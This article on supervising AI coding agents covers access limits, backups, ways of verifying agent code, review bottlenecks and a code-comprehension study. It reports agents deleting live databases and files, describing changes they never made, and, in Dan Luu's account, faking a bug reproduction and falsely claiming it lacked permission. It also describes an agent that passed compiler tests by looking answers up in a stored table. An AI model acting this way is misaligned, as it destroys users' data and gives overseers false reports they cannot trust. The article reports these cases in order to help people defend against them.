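### Limited access, undo and backups

Limiting each agent's access would have prevented all three deletions without relying on a person to read a prompt carefully. Lemkin's agent needed access only to a development database, Grigorev's needed access only to the new website, and PocketOS's did not need the ability to delete live data.

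Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about the cause of a similar incident, but the access involved matters more than the cause. According to Reuters, the newspaper reported that a 13-hour interruption to a cost-tracking service in December 2025 began when Amazon's agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon denies that AI was to blame and says a person set up access incorrectly. The Decoder reports that Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts may be partly right, because an agent can choose a bad action that tighter permissions would have prevented. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

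Limiting access can also reduce the number of prompts. A sandbox limits an agent to the files and connections it needs, so most actions inside it can go ahead without approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Sandboxing works only if the boundary is where the developer thinks it is. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays an unconfirmed Reddit account of an agent that, while cleaning out a test folder, followed links to a developer's working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files.

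Being able to undo actions protects against harmful ones that access limits still allow. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its website, but it carried out deletion requests from programs immediately. It now applies the delay to both.

Backups are for losses that nobody notices in time to undo. In both 2026 cases, the same action deleted the data and its ordinary backups, and the data could be recovered only because the hosting company had another copy. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform does not control. Every night, a program also builds a new database from Amazon's automatic backup and checks that it can read the data, since a backup that has never been restored may not work.

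Undo and backups can't reverse a leak, such as an agent uploading a customer list to a public site. Secrets and personal data have to be protected beforehand, by keeping them out of the agent's reach or by blocking the upload.

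## How do developers find errors in code they did not write?

Access limits and backups protect a company's data from an agent's actions, but someone has to examine the code or run it to find an error such as a wrong total in a report. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 63% compared an agent's work with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff, 38% relied on tests and 12% on another AI tool. Each method misses errors that another would catch, so the best choice depends on which errors agents tend to make.

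### Typical errors

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents found it hard to spot faults in code that looked plausible. In a smaller survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced agent users named subtle bugs that pass review as a concern, more than named any other. For example, the faulty line in the monthly report, `end = last_day_of_month(start)`, looks correct and is wrong only because a function elsewhere leaves out the end date.

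Agents can also make a fault harder to see when the program runs. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Ververs and colleagues, complains that agents tend to "swallow errors", meaning that their code catches an error message and discards it. He would rather have the program crash. If an agent stops an export from crashing by skipping every order it can't read, the export finishes with those orders missing. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty and that users typically caught errors only by inspecting the output.

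Coding agents sometimes report work they have not done. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent pull requests with the code. An automatic score marked 1.7% as badly inconsistent. The researchers also classified by hand 432 pull requests that were at least partly inconsistent. The most common problem (45.4%) was a description of changes that the agent had not made.

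The 1.7% is a rough figure. In a hand-checked sample, the score found only 55% of the clearly inconsistent pull requests, and about a quarter of those it flagged were not clearly inconsistent. Some flagged pull requests were probably unfinished work rather than false reports, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Developers accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. The score also can't detect when the code and its description both leave out something the user asked for.

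An unnoticed omission can affect later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from earlier ones. When the starting code had been verified, every model's code scored within 4 points of the developers' own as a foundation for further work. The paper concludes that agents left alone are held back more by mistakes they can't see than by the code they write, because every later request builds on those mistakes.

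**Needless complexity.** Code can produce the right result and still be much longer or more complicated than necessary. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of their respondents watched for this. Ververs and colleagues quote a developer who threw away all of an agent's working code because it was "obviously the wrong approach". Tests seldom reveal this problem because they check what the code does, not how hard it will be to change.

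### Tests that pass without testing much

Agents often write tests along with the code, but a passing test may be weak evidence that the program works. One common reason is that the test uses a mock, a stand-in for a real component. Mocks are useful when the real component is slow, expensive or risky to use, such as a service that charges credit cards. But the test then checks the program against the mock's behaviour, which may differ from the real component's.

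Here is a test that an agent might write for the missing orders in the monthly report:

```python
def test_report_includes_last_day():
    order = Order(date(2026, 3, 31), amount=40)
    with patch("reports.orders_between", return_value=[order]):
        assert monthly_report([order], 2026, 3) == 40
```

The line with `patch` replaces `orders_between` with a mock that returns the order whatever dates it receives. The report therefore adds up to 40 and the test passes, even if nobody has fixed the fault. Without the mock, the real function would receive 31 March as the end date and leave the order out, so the report would show 0 and the test would fail.

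In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 projects. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of commits made without an agent. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

The researchers counted a commit if it introduced at least one new name containing a word such as "mock" or "fake". They did not judge whether each mock was necessary or whether the tests caught faults, so the finding doesn't establish that agents use too many mocks. Agents' commits also tend to be larger, which gives them more chances to include such a name, so size may explain part of the gap. Hora and Robbes suggest adding advice on mocks to the project's guidance file. For the monthly report, one line would be enough: "Use the real `orders_between`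 in tests."

### Comparing the work with the requirement

The simplest check is to go through the request item by item and look for each one in the finished program. For the spreadsheet export, a developer would look for the button, open an exported file, and check that refunds appear as negative amounts. This catches missing parts and misunderstandings without the developer having to read the code. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of agent-built applications in which a substantial proportion of failures came from requirements that the agent had omitted or misunderstood.

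The developer has to check the program itself, because an agent's summary may describe work the agent never did. Checking the program against the request still misses faults in anything the request leaves out. Shukla and colleagues describe an events application that checked each new username as the member typed it, but then stored certain characters in a different form. Members whose names contained those characters could not log in. The product's requirements didn't cover how to store such characters, so a developer working through them would have had no reason to test a username that contained one.

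### Reading the diff

Unlike a requirements check, a diff shows how the agent did the work. Reading it is the best way to catch needless complexity, discarded error messages and unrequested changes, such as the altered date format in the export task. The diff also shows which parts of a test are mocks.

Reading the diff is less effective when a fault depends on code outside it. If an agent had written the monthly report from scratch, the diff would not have included the existing `orders_between` function, and a reviewer would have had to open that function to see the fault. A missing feature is also easy to overlook, because the diff has no line for the reviewer to question.

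*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people notice faults in a coding agent's finished work. Thirty-six participants worked on Python tasks with an agent that gave them correct code, faulty code that failed the checks, or faulty code that passed them. Participants readily identified the faults when the checks failed but often missed those that passed, even when they felt highly confident.

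Many of the participants who missed a silent fault had checked something. Some made only general checks, some ran nothing that could have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. They needed a check whose result would differ if the code were wrong, such as running the monthly report with a single order on 31 March. Spending more time looking might not have helped. The participants were working on set tasks, so developers who know their own project might do better.

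### Reproducing the fault by hand

A developer reproduces a fault by making it happen in the real program before the fix, then repeats the same steps afterwards. For the monthly report, this means entering an order dated 31 March, confirming that the report leaves it out, and checking that it appears once the agent has finished. A practitioner quoted by Ververs and colleagues gives the general rule that code doesn't work until you have seen it do the right thing yourself.

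In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) gives an example of why developers may need to do this themselves. In 2025 he asked Codex to find which commit had introduced a user interface bug, and gave it a range of dates to search. The agent first named a commit from after that range, which was impossible, and its next one or two answers were also plainly wrong. It then named a plausible commit, and when Luu asked for proof, it reported that it had written a test and confirmed the answer.

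Luu asked for a video of the fault in the normal test environment, with the whole application running. The agent falsely said that it lacked permission and offered to record the fault in an automated browser instead. Its video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu found the video convincing, but something felt wrong, so he ran both versions himself. The agent had built an artificial browser environment that produced a fake version of the fault instead of reproducing the real one.

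The model is now old, and Luu still asks agents for videos of faults that should be visible on screen. He finds that requiring a video somewhat reduces the number of false reports, and that having agents examine the video and the code that made it reduces the number further. But a video can only support an agent's claim if it shows the real program, and Luu couldn't tell from watching it whether it did.

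Reproducing a reported fault by hand catches invented faults, wrong explanations and fixes that don't work, but it misses anything the developer doesn't try. Someone who checked only the monthly report after the agent's first fix would have seen the right total and missed the new fault in the yearly report. Reproducing faults by hand is also slow, and an occasional fault may not appear while the developer is watching.

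### Writing a failing test first

An automated test can repeat the same check whenever the code changes. To make sure the test can detect the fault, the developer or agent writes it before the fix and confirms that it fails. The test should pass after the fix. The mocked test above would not meet this standard because it passes on the broken program.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team applies the same standard to programming tasks used for training. Each set of tests must fail on the faulty version of a project and pass on the corrected one. Meeting this standard doesn't guarantee that the tests match the task. Some tests in the team's collection checked behaviour unrelated to the instructions, and others expected output that reproduced a spelling mistake.

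A test can also fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a misspelled function name, so the developer should read the failure message. "Expected 40, got 0" would confirm that the test failed because of the missing order, but "No such function" would not.

A new feature has no known fault to reproduce, so its tests have to come from the request. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) compared tests that a model wrote with and without a detailed specification, which is a list of the rules the code must follow. The tests based on the specification caught more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Much of the benefit came from writing one test for each rule, which covered invalid inputs that the model would otherwise have left out. The specification helped the tests catch missing rules, but not mistakes in an algorithm's logic.

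Writing a failing test first checks only the cases in that test. It can miss regressions elsewhere, and an agent that can see the test may pass it without solving the problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent stored the correct outputs for the test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. Its compiler passed 97% of the tests the agent could see and none of the hidden ones.

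### Random inputs and a rule that must always hold

An ordinary test checks one input that somebody chose. In a randomized test, the developer states a rule, and a program generates many inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. Programmers call this property-based testing when the rule describes a property of the result, and often call the broader practice fuzzing.

A fault in a published Python package for Amazon's cloud shows what this can find. The function below, slightly simplified, should cut a dictionary, a collection of named values, into pieces of a given size:

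```python
def slice_dictionary(data, size):
    for _ in range(0, len(data), size):
        yield {key: data[key] for key in islice(data, size)}
```

Every piece is the same as the first, because `islice` starts again from the first name in the dictionary each time. A reader of the diff could easily miss this, since the loop runs once for each piece and `islice` takes the right number of names. A test with three values and a piece size of five would pass, because there would be only one piece.

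Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent look for rules that the code in 100 Python packages ought to obey. For this function, it chose the rule that putting the pieces back together must give the original dictionary. A version of its test looks like this:

```python
@given(
    data=st.dictionaries(st.text(min_size=1), st.integers()),
    size=st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=20),
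)
def test_pieces_rebuild_the_original(data, size):
    rebuilt = {}
    for piece in slice_dictionary(data, size):
        rebuilt.update(piece)
    assert rebuilt == data
```

The lines after `@given` tell Hypothesis, a Python testing library, to generate dictionaries and piece sizes. When it finds an input that breaks the rule, it tries simpler ones and reports the simplest that still fails. Here it reported a dictionary with two keys, `'0'` and `'00'`, split into pieces of one key each. Both pieces contained `'0'`, so `'00'` was missing from the rebuilt dictionary. The agent proposed a fix that starts each piece where the previous one ended, and the package's maintainers merged a patch.

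The rule would miss other faults in the same function. For example, the test would still pass if `slice_dictionary` ignored the size and returned the whole dictionary as one piece. A second rule, that no piece may be larger than the requested size, would catch that fault.

A randomized test also needs inputs that can break its rule. A useful rule for the sales program is that the twelve monthly reports for a year must add up to the yearly report. This could catch both the original fault and the regression from the agent's first fix. But suppose the test checks the 2026 reports 100 times, each time with one order on a random day in 2026 or 2027. The original fault appears only if an order falls on the last day of a month in 2026 (12 days out of 730), and the regression only if one falls on 1 January 2027:

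chance of finding the original fault = 1 − (1 − 12/730)^100 ≈ 81%

chance of finding the regression = 1 − (1 − 1/730)^100 ≈ 13%

The developer can greatly improve the second figure by telling the program to favour dates near the ends of months and years.

When a randomized test fails, the rule it checks may be wrong instead of the code. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested the rule that Easter always falls on a Sunday and found a function that broke it. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function could also use an older calendar. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth, checked a random sample of 50 from the rest, and judged 56% of the sample valid and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers.

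When two parts of a program conflict, a written requirement can show which one is wrong. Shukla and colleagues describe a chat application with two copies of the rule for removing a member. One copy decided whether to show the "kick" button, the other carried out the removal, and they gave different results for members of equal rank. An agent given only the code found the conflict but proposed changing the correct copy. An agent also given the requirements, which allowed members to remove others of equal rank, proposed the right fix.

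### Asking independent agents to check

A developer can also have agents look for errors in code they did not write. Luu has several agents repeatedly check each reported bug, which he finds substantially reduces false reports. He tells some of them to disagree, and another imitates Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and tends to object to unnecessary complexity. Luu concedes that none of this replaces human observation, and his conclusions come from his own projects.

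One developer asked agents to explain when a bug had been introduced, and they were wrong about half the time, even after several rounds of independent analysis. Requiring them to test their explanations by running code removed most of the wrong answers. This worked better than having agents check one another's reasoning, and doing both worked better still.

Agents are likely to miss the same faults if they begin with the same misunderstanding. Shukla and colleagues report earlier findings that a tester who reads faulty code tends to treat its bugs as intended behaviour. Their own agent therefore had to write a list of rules from the requirements before it could open the code. They compared it with an agent that took its rules from the code alone, using the same model for both, on 25 applications:

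| Found by | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|
| Both agents | 70 |
| Only the agent that began with the requirements | 56 |
| Only the agent that used the code alone | 43 |

The bugs that only the requirements-first agent found were more often faults in the product's behaviour. In one case, a person who followed a public account could remain "pending" indefinitely because they had asked to follow it when it was private. The code-only agent more often found crashes caused by badly formed input. A developer who wants a second opinion may therefore gain more by giving the second agent different information than by asking the same question twice.

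The exact split is less certain because the two agents also had different instructions, and two runs of a single agent can find different bugs by chance. A model decided which test failures were real bugs, though people who checked 25 of its decisions found them all valid.

### Can heavy testing replace routine review?

Luu says he is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed, because he thinks good randomized testing finds far more bugs than review for the same effort. His argument doesn't depend on the volume of code, although one developer with agents can now produce more than ten people could review.

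Luu's main evidence comes from Centaur, a processor design company where he spent the first decade of his career. When he left in 2013, it had about 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests constantly. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new tests, and the rest repeated old ones. The engineers kept nearly every test that had found a bug they later fixed, and the full collection took three months to run. They wrote almost no tests by hand and reviewed code only when someone wanted help with a tricky part. Luu says the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

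He also argues that most software companies waste testing time by running the same tests on every change, when a thousand different tests would be more likely to find a bug than one test run a thousand times. He estimates that Centaur spent 55% of its effort on testing. He doubts that a software company would match Centaur's results just by putting as much effort into testing, because Centaur's test engineers had specialised in the work for years.

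This is good evidence that a company can make a complex product reliable without routine review, but weaker evidence that review finds few bugs. Luu recalls that a group at Centaur once read through all the code and found only a few bugs, but heavy testing had already removed most of those they could have found. Luu acknowledges that the group had little practice at reviewing.

A processor may also be easier to test than most software, because its instruction set defines the right result for each operation. The sales company may have no such definition for its refund rules. Luu says he has since tried the method on every type of software that people told him it wouldn't suit, and that it worked each time, but he gives no bug counts comparable to Centaur's.

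He is much less impressed by tests that agents write on their own. He reports that people who care about testing rate them between worthless and marginally useful. Programs that agents write to generate random inputs often find real and serious bugs within minutes, but they miss basic cases that a person working in a hurry would cover. Even after he explains how to vary the inputs, agents combine the variations badly unless he gives them detailed directions. His argument therefore supports testing that a skilled person designs and corrects, but gives little support for telling an agent to "write tests" and merging whatever passes.

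Tests of any kind catch only violations of properties that someone thought to state. Zhao and colleagues found an example in a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it on a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs, and it passed them all. It passed 83% of the 299 tests that Zhao and colleagues gave it, 150 of which came from that same collection. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gave three numbers to a function that accepts two.

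The original collection contained only valid programs, so it could not reveal this fault, and adding more valid programs would not have helped. The rule that a compiler must reject invalid code is easy to test once somebody states it, but the Qwen Team points out that people often can't fully describe what they want until they see a result that violates it.

Luu uses customers' complaints to find errors after release. He built a system that turns the complaints into proposed fixes and tries to add tests that would catch the same fault again. This can reveal rules that nobody had stated, but only after a customer has run into the problem. That may be acceptable for a misplaced button, but not for a payroll system that underpays people. A person at his company still reviews every proposed fix.

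A reviewer can sometimes notice a missing rule before release, though not reliably, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants showed. Shukla and colleagues suggest giving people something shorter to read than the code. Their agent lists its rules in plain language, so a reviewer can compare what the agent tested with what the product should do. For the sales program, the list might include the rules that every order belongs to exactly one month, that refunds reduce the total, and that the twelve months add up to the year's total. The accountant could read the list in a minute and ask why it leaves out cancelled orders.

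## Can human review keep up with the code agents produce?

Human review has not kept up with agents' code at many companies. Finished changes wait longer for approval, or people look closely at a smaller share of them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Heavy testing can replace some review, as Luu argues, but most teams still expect a person to approve a change before it is merged into the shared code.

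### More code without clearly more software

The best evidence on whole companies is the Harvard study mentioned earlier, by Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They used data from Jellyfish, a platform that measures the work of engineering teams. The data cover 300 million events, such as commits and pull requests, at more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes the method as a difference-in-differences comparison. Companies adopted agents at different times, so the researchers could compare the change at a company after adoption with the change at other companies over the same period.

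| Measure | Change after a company adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Completed tasks and features | No statistically significant change |
| Average time from submission to merge | +49% |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

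The 49% is a rise from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Those days include waiting and corrections as well as reading. The article's opening summary also gives 49% for comments, but its main text and other accounts give 35%.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by how quickly companies closed the tickets that track tasks and whole features. If tickets had grown larger, output could have risen without companies closing them faster, but UA.News reports that ticket size and complexity did not change. A result that isn't statistically significant still doesn't prove that output stayed the same, because differences between companies can make a modest rise hard to detect. By the end of the study, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, leaving few companies without them for comparison.

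*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that the amount of finished software rose, but much less than the amount of code. Completion tools, interactive agents and autonomous agents together increased commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

Such a gap may have causes other than review. A preliminary version of the Harvard study, which covered 500 companies, also found no significant rise in features. Jellyfish suggested in its comments on that version that teams might be using AI mostly on low-risk bugs and maintenance, or spending the time they saved on extra testing. Jellyfish also said pull requests were moving faster at that stage, the reverse of the later result. The results may differ because the preliminary version covered AI coding tools in general, while the later figures are for agents.

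### A queue for review

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains the gap with Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management theory in which the slowest step of a process limits the output of the whole. A small example shows how this works. Suppose a company's developers submit 100 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 110. Agents then raise submissions by 23%, to 123 a week. The reviewers still finish only 110, and the rest pile up:

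backlog after n weeks = n × (submitted per week − reviewed per week)

After eight weeks the backlog is 8 × (123 − 110) = 104 pull requests. A new one waits almost a week for review, and the company delivers 10% more than before, not 23%. If each review also takes 10% longer because the drafts need more correction, the reviewers finish only 100 a week and the company delivers no more than it did without agents.

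| | Submitted per week | Reviewed per week | Backlog after 8 weeks | Wait for a new pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 100 | 0 | None |
| More code | 123 | 110 | 104 | 6.6 days |
| More code, slower reviews | 123 | 100 | 184 | 12.9 days |
| The same, with 14% more reviewers | 123 | 114 | 72 | 4.4 days |

In the last three rows, making the agents faster would only lengthen the backlog.

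Real pull requests arrive unevenly, so a queue can form even when reviewers have time to spare over the week as a whole. In the simplest standard model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from submission to the end of review is:

average time in weeks = 1 ÷ (review capacity per week − submissions per week)

With a capacity of 110 submissions a week, an increase from 100 to 103 lengthens the average time from 1/10 of a week to 1/7, or by 43%. For a team already close to its limit, a very small increase in work could therefore cause a delay like the one Chen and Stratton found, without the backlog growing indefinitely.

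Some projects have responded by letting fewer pull requests into the review queue. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. GitHub also lets projects turn off pull requests. As *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out, a project that does so disappears from later samples of new pull requests, so studies using those samples may miss some of the projects under the most pressure.

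### More code, worse drafts or stricter rules

Chen and Stratton's figures allow a rough check on how much of the delay comes from volume. Total employment did not change significantly, so about 14% more reviewers had about 30% more code to read, which means each reviewer had roughly 14% more. The queue example shows that even this modest increase is enough to cause delay if reviewers had little time to spare.

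Reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests, and volume alone does not easily explain the increase. Worse drafts would explain it, and they would also lengthen the queue, because a rejected change has to be reviewed again once it is corrected. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if better AI code reduces the need for manual review, but that their data do not yet show this happening.

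The 35% rise in comments is weaker evidence of worse drafts, because by March 2026 AI tools were writing 23.3% of review comments at these companies. If the 35% includes those comments, and AI wrote almost none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04).

Reviewers may also have become more demanding. A third revision takes a colleague an afternoon, but an agent may finish it in minutes, so a reviewer has less reason to let small faults through.

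Stricter approval rules could also explain part of the effect. A company that introduces agents might, in the same month, start requiring two people to approve every change. Changes would then take longer, more employees would review code, and the additional reviewer could ask for corrections, even if the drafts were no worse. A comparison based on the date of adoption would include these consequences in the effects of the agents. Records of when each company changed its approval settings would help separate the effects of the rules from those of the agents.

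LinearB's *AI in software development* measures waiting and reviewing separately across 8.1 million pull requests. Those from agents waited 17.6 hours for a review to begin, compared with 3.4 hours for work done without AI, but reviewers then finished them faster. This suggests that much of the delay comes before review starts. Reviewers may have lacked time, or they may have chosen to leave agents' work until last. Only 32.7% of AI pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of the others, which could mean that the drafts were worse or that nobody cared much about the changes. LinearB sells tools for managing this kind of work, so it benefits if companies see a problem.

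More code and more rework probably both contribute, but the evidence does not show how much of the 3.45 extra days each one causes.

### When people review less

A company can also avoid a review backlog by checking fewer changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

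The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful review.

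There was no visible decline in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. But both measures depend on somebody noticing a fault, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The goal counted merged pull requests, which also gave everyone a reason to approve quickly. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and was unusually keen on them, so other companies may respond differently.

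### One developer, start to finish

When a colleague reviews a change that someone else wrote, two people have thought about it, but the person who asks an agent for a change may also be the only one who reviews it. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how often only one person handles an agent's work, using 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, one developer did all the reviewing and correcting in 78.9% of them. The share rises to nearly nine in ten when it includes cases where one person reviewed the agent's work without changing it.

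Pull requests with a single reviewer merged about as often as those that involved several people (81.2% and 80.3%). These rates are weak evidence of whether a second person improves the code. Single reviewers most often handled new features, while groups most often handled bug fixes, and the data do not cover what happened to the code after the merge. A second reviewer could prevent many faults without changing the merge rate, because a pull request usually merges once somebody has corrected it.

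The 78.9% figure also doesn't show that agents drove other reviewers away. Many public projects have one active maintainer, who would have reviewed the work alone anyway, and there is no equivalent figure for code written by people. Most of the projects were not under pressure, since the median one received only one or two agent pull requests in the three months. But even small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests mostly kept to one reviewer, so more work from agents did not lead them to share the reviewing.

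### Agents that review agents' code

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about AI and code review. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. In the same survey, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it.

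Those answers are compatible. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them must have said yes to both (47 + 82 − 100), so in many organisations the agent's review comes on top of a person's. The question also doesn't define "the same agent". Asking a fresh session to look for faults is a better check than asking an agent whether the code it has just written is good, though either check may repeat a misunderstanding the agent started with.

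Of the respondents, 38% thought review had become slower since their organisations adopted AI, 25% thought it had become faster, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. These answers suit the commercial interests of a company selling automated review. They point in the same direction as Chen and Stratton's result, but they are impressions, and only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach users.

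Which changes people choose to review may matter more than how much they review in total. In the survey, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, would sort changes by how they could fail and how much damage they could do. Changes to payments, access rights or the structure of a database would go to an engineer who owns that area. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes merge without human review, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for review loses that freedom until their record improves. This is a sensible use of limited time, provided somebody can tell which changes are low-risk. The agent's first fix to the monthly report altered one line and would probably have been classed as low-risk.

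AI review is common but still does a minor part of the work at most companies. By March 2026, 80% of the companies Chen and Stratton studied used it, but it produced less than a quarter of the comments. Accounts of the study also put AI's share at 10.8%, but they differ on whether that is a share of reviews or of pull requests. AI's role may have grown since then. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites a September 2026 GitHub announcement that Copilot's code review can approve pull requests, so an approval no longer shows that a person looked at the pull request.

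### Have agents made reviewers careless?

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less over time, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) looked for this in 669 developers across 103 public projects, before and after agents arrived. The developers came from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 agent pull requests from GitHub. After agents arrived, the developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

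A before-and-after comparison would have ended there and concluded that agents made developers careless. But Awan also followed 228 developers in projects without agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average review went from four comments to three in both groups:

effect of agents = (3 − 4) − (3 − 4) = 0

The before-and-after comparison uses only the first bracket, so it treats the whole decline in thoroughness as an effect of agents. Subtracting the second bracket removes the changes that affected everyone. Awan concludes that wider changes in software development explain the decline better than agents do.

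Several figures about review lack this kind of control. The analytics company Faros AI compared each organisation's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use, across 22,000 developers. It found that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and that the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Those figures also include the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods, such as layoffs or a new release schedule. The decline in human review that He and colleagues observed has no comparison group either, but AI is a very likely cause because pull requests tripled and AI was writing most of them by the end.

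Developers in Awan's control group, whose projects show no agent activity, may still use agents privately or at work, and may have picked up the habit of quick approval there. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that agents in a project changed how its developers review, but AI may still have contributed to the wider trend.

The trend is also the opposite of the one Chen and Stratton found, where companies took longer over each change and asked for more corrections. One possible reason is that companies can assign paid staff to review and have customers who complain about faults, while a volunteer with a full inbox has to be quick. The two studies also measure different things. A reviewer can spend less time on each change even as changes wait longer for review.

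Awan did find that developers in projects with agents tested slightly more and that their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, changes that the control group did not share. Awan interprets the longer descriptions as developers putting more effort into documentation, but agents often write the descriptions themselves, and reviewers then have more to read.

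## Do developers who use agents understand their own code less?

In the experiments so far, people who have AI write their code usually understand that code less well than people who write more of it themselves. Only one experiment has properly tested this with a coding agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, then tested their code comprehension by asking what their code contained, what it did and how it would behave if changed. Students who used the agent did worse on the first two and about equally well on the third.

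### The game and the questions

The students had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. They did not know that they would later answer questions about their code. The researchers randomly assigned each student either an agent or a chatbot, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files directly and summarised its changes, which the student could accept or reject. The chatbot could not see the files and gave only short, generic snippets, so its users had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of AI help and has no group that worked without AI.

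Students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All students then answered 12 questions about their code, three of each type below, and could see only the snippets included in the questions. A model wrote the questions from each student's files, and the researchers checked samples of the questions.

| What it tests | Sample question | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
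| Names | Which of these functions exist in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Own code | Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Purpose | What is `renderBoard` mainly for? (It makes the displayed board match the stored one.) | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Effect of a change | What would happen if only the status line's ID in the HTML changed from `status` to `game-status`? (The line would never update.) | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

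The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.8 is large.

The agent's users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when asked to pick out their own code from two snippets. This was the largest gap, but also the least surprising, since most of them had never typed the code. The gap in knowing what a function is for matters more, because someone who doesn't know that will struggle to judge a change to it.

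Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that people still learn how the website behaves when they work with an agent. Both groups got about a quarter of these questions wrong, so a difference could have shown up. But each student answered only three of them, so the data would still fit a true gap of 15 percentage points in either direction.

The agent's users also had more code to remember. Their main file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot's users. The comprehension gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much of the game each student had completed, but they did not adjust for the length of the code.

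### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add a win for occupying all four corners, colours for the symbols and a reset button to their own game. Everyone used the chatbot for this, so nobody could delegate writing the code. Students who had used the agent earlier scored about 4 points higher, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment found no clear difference.

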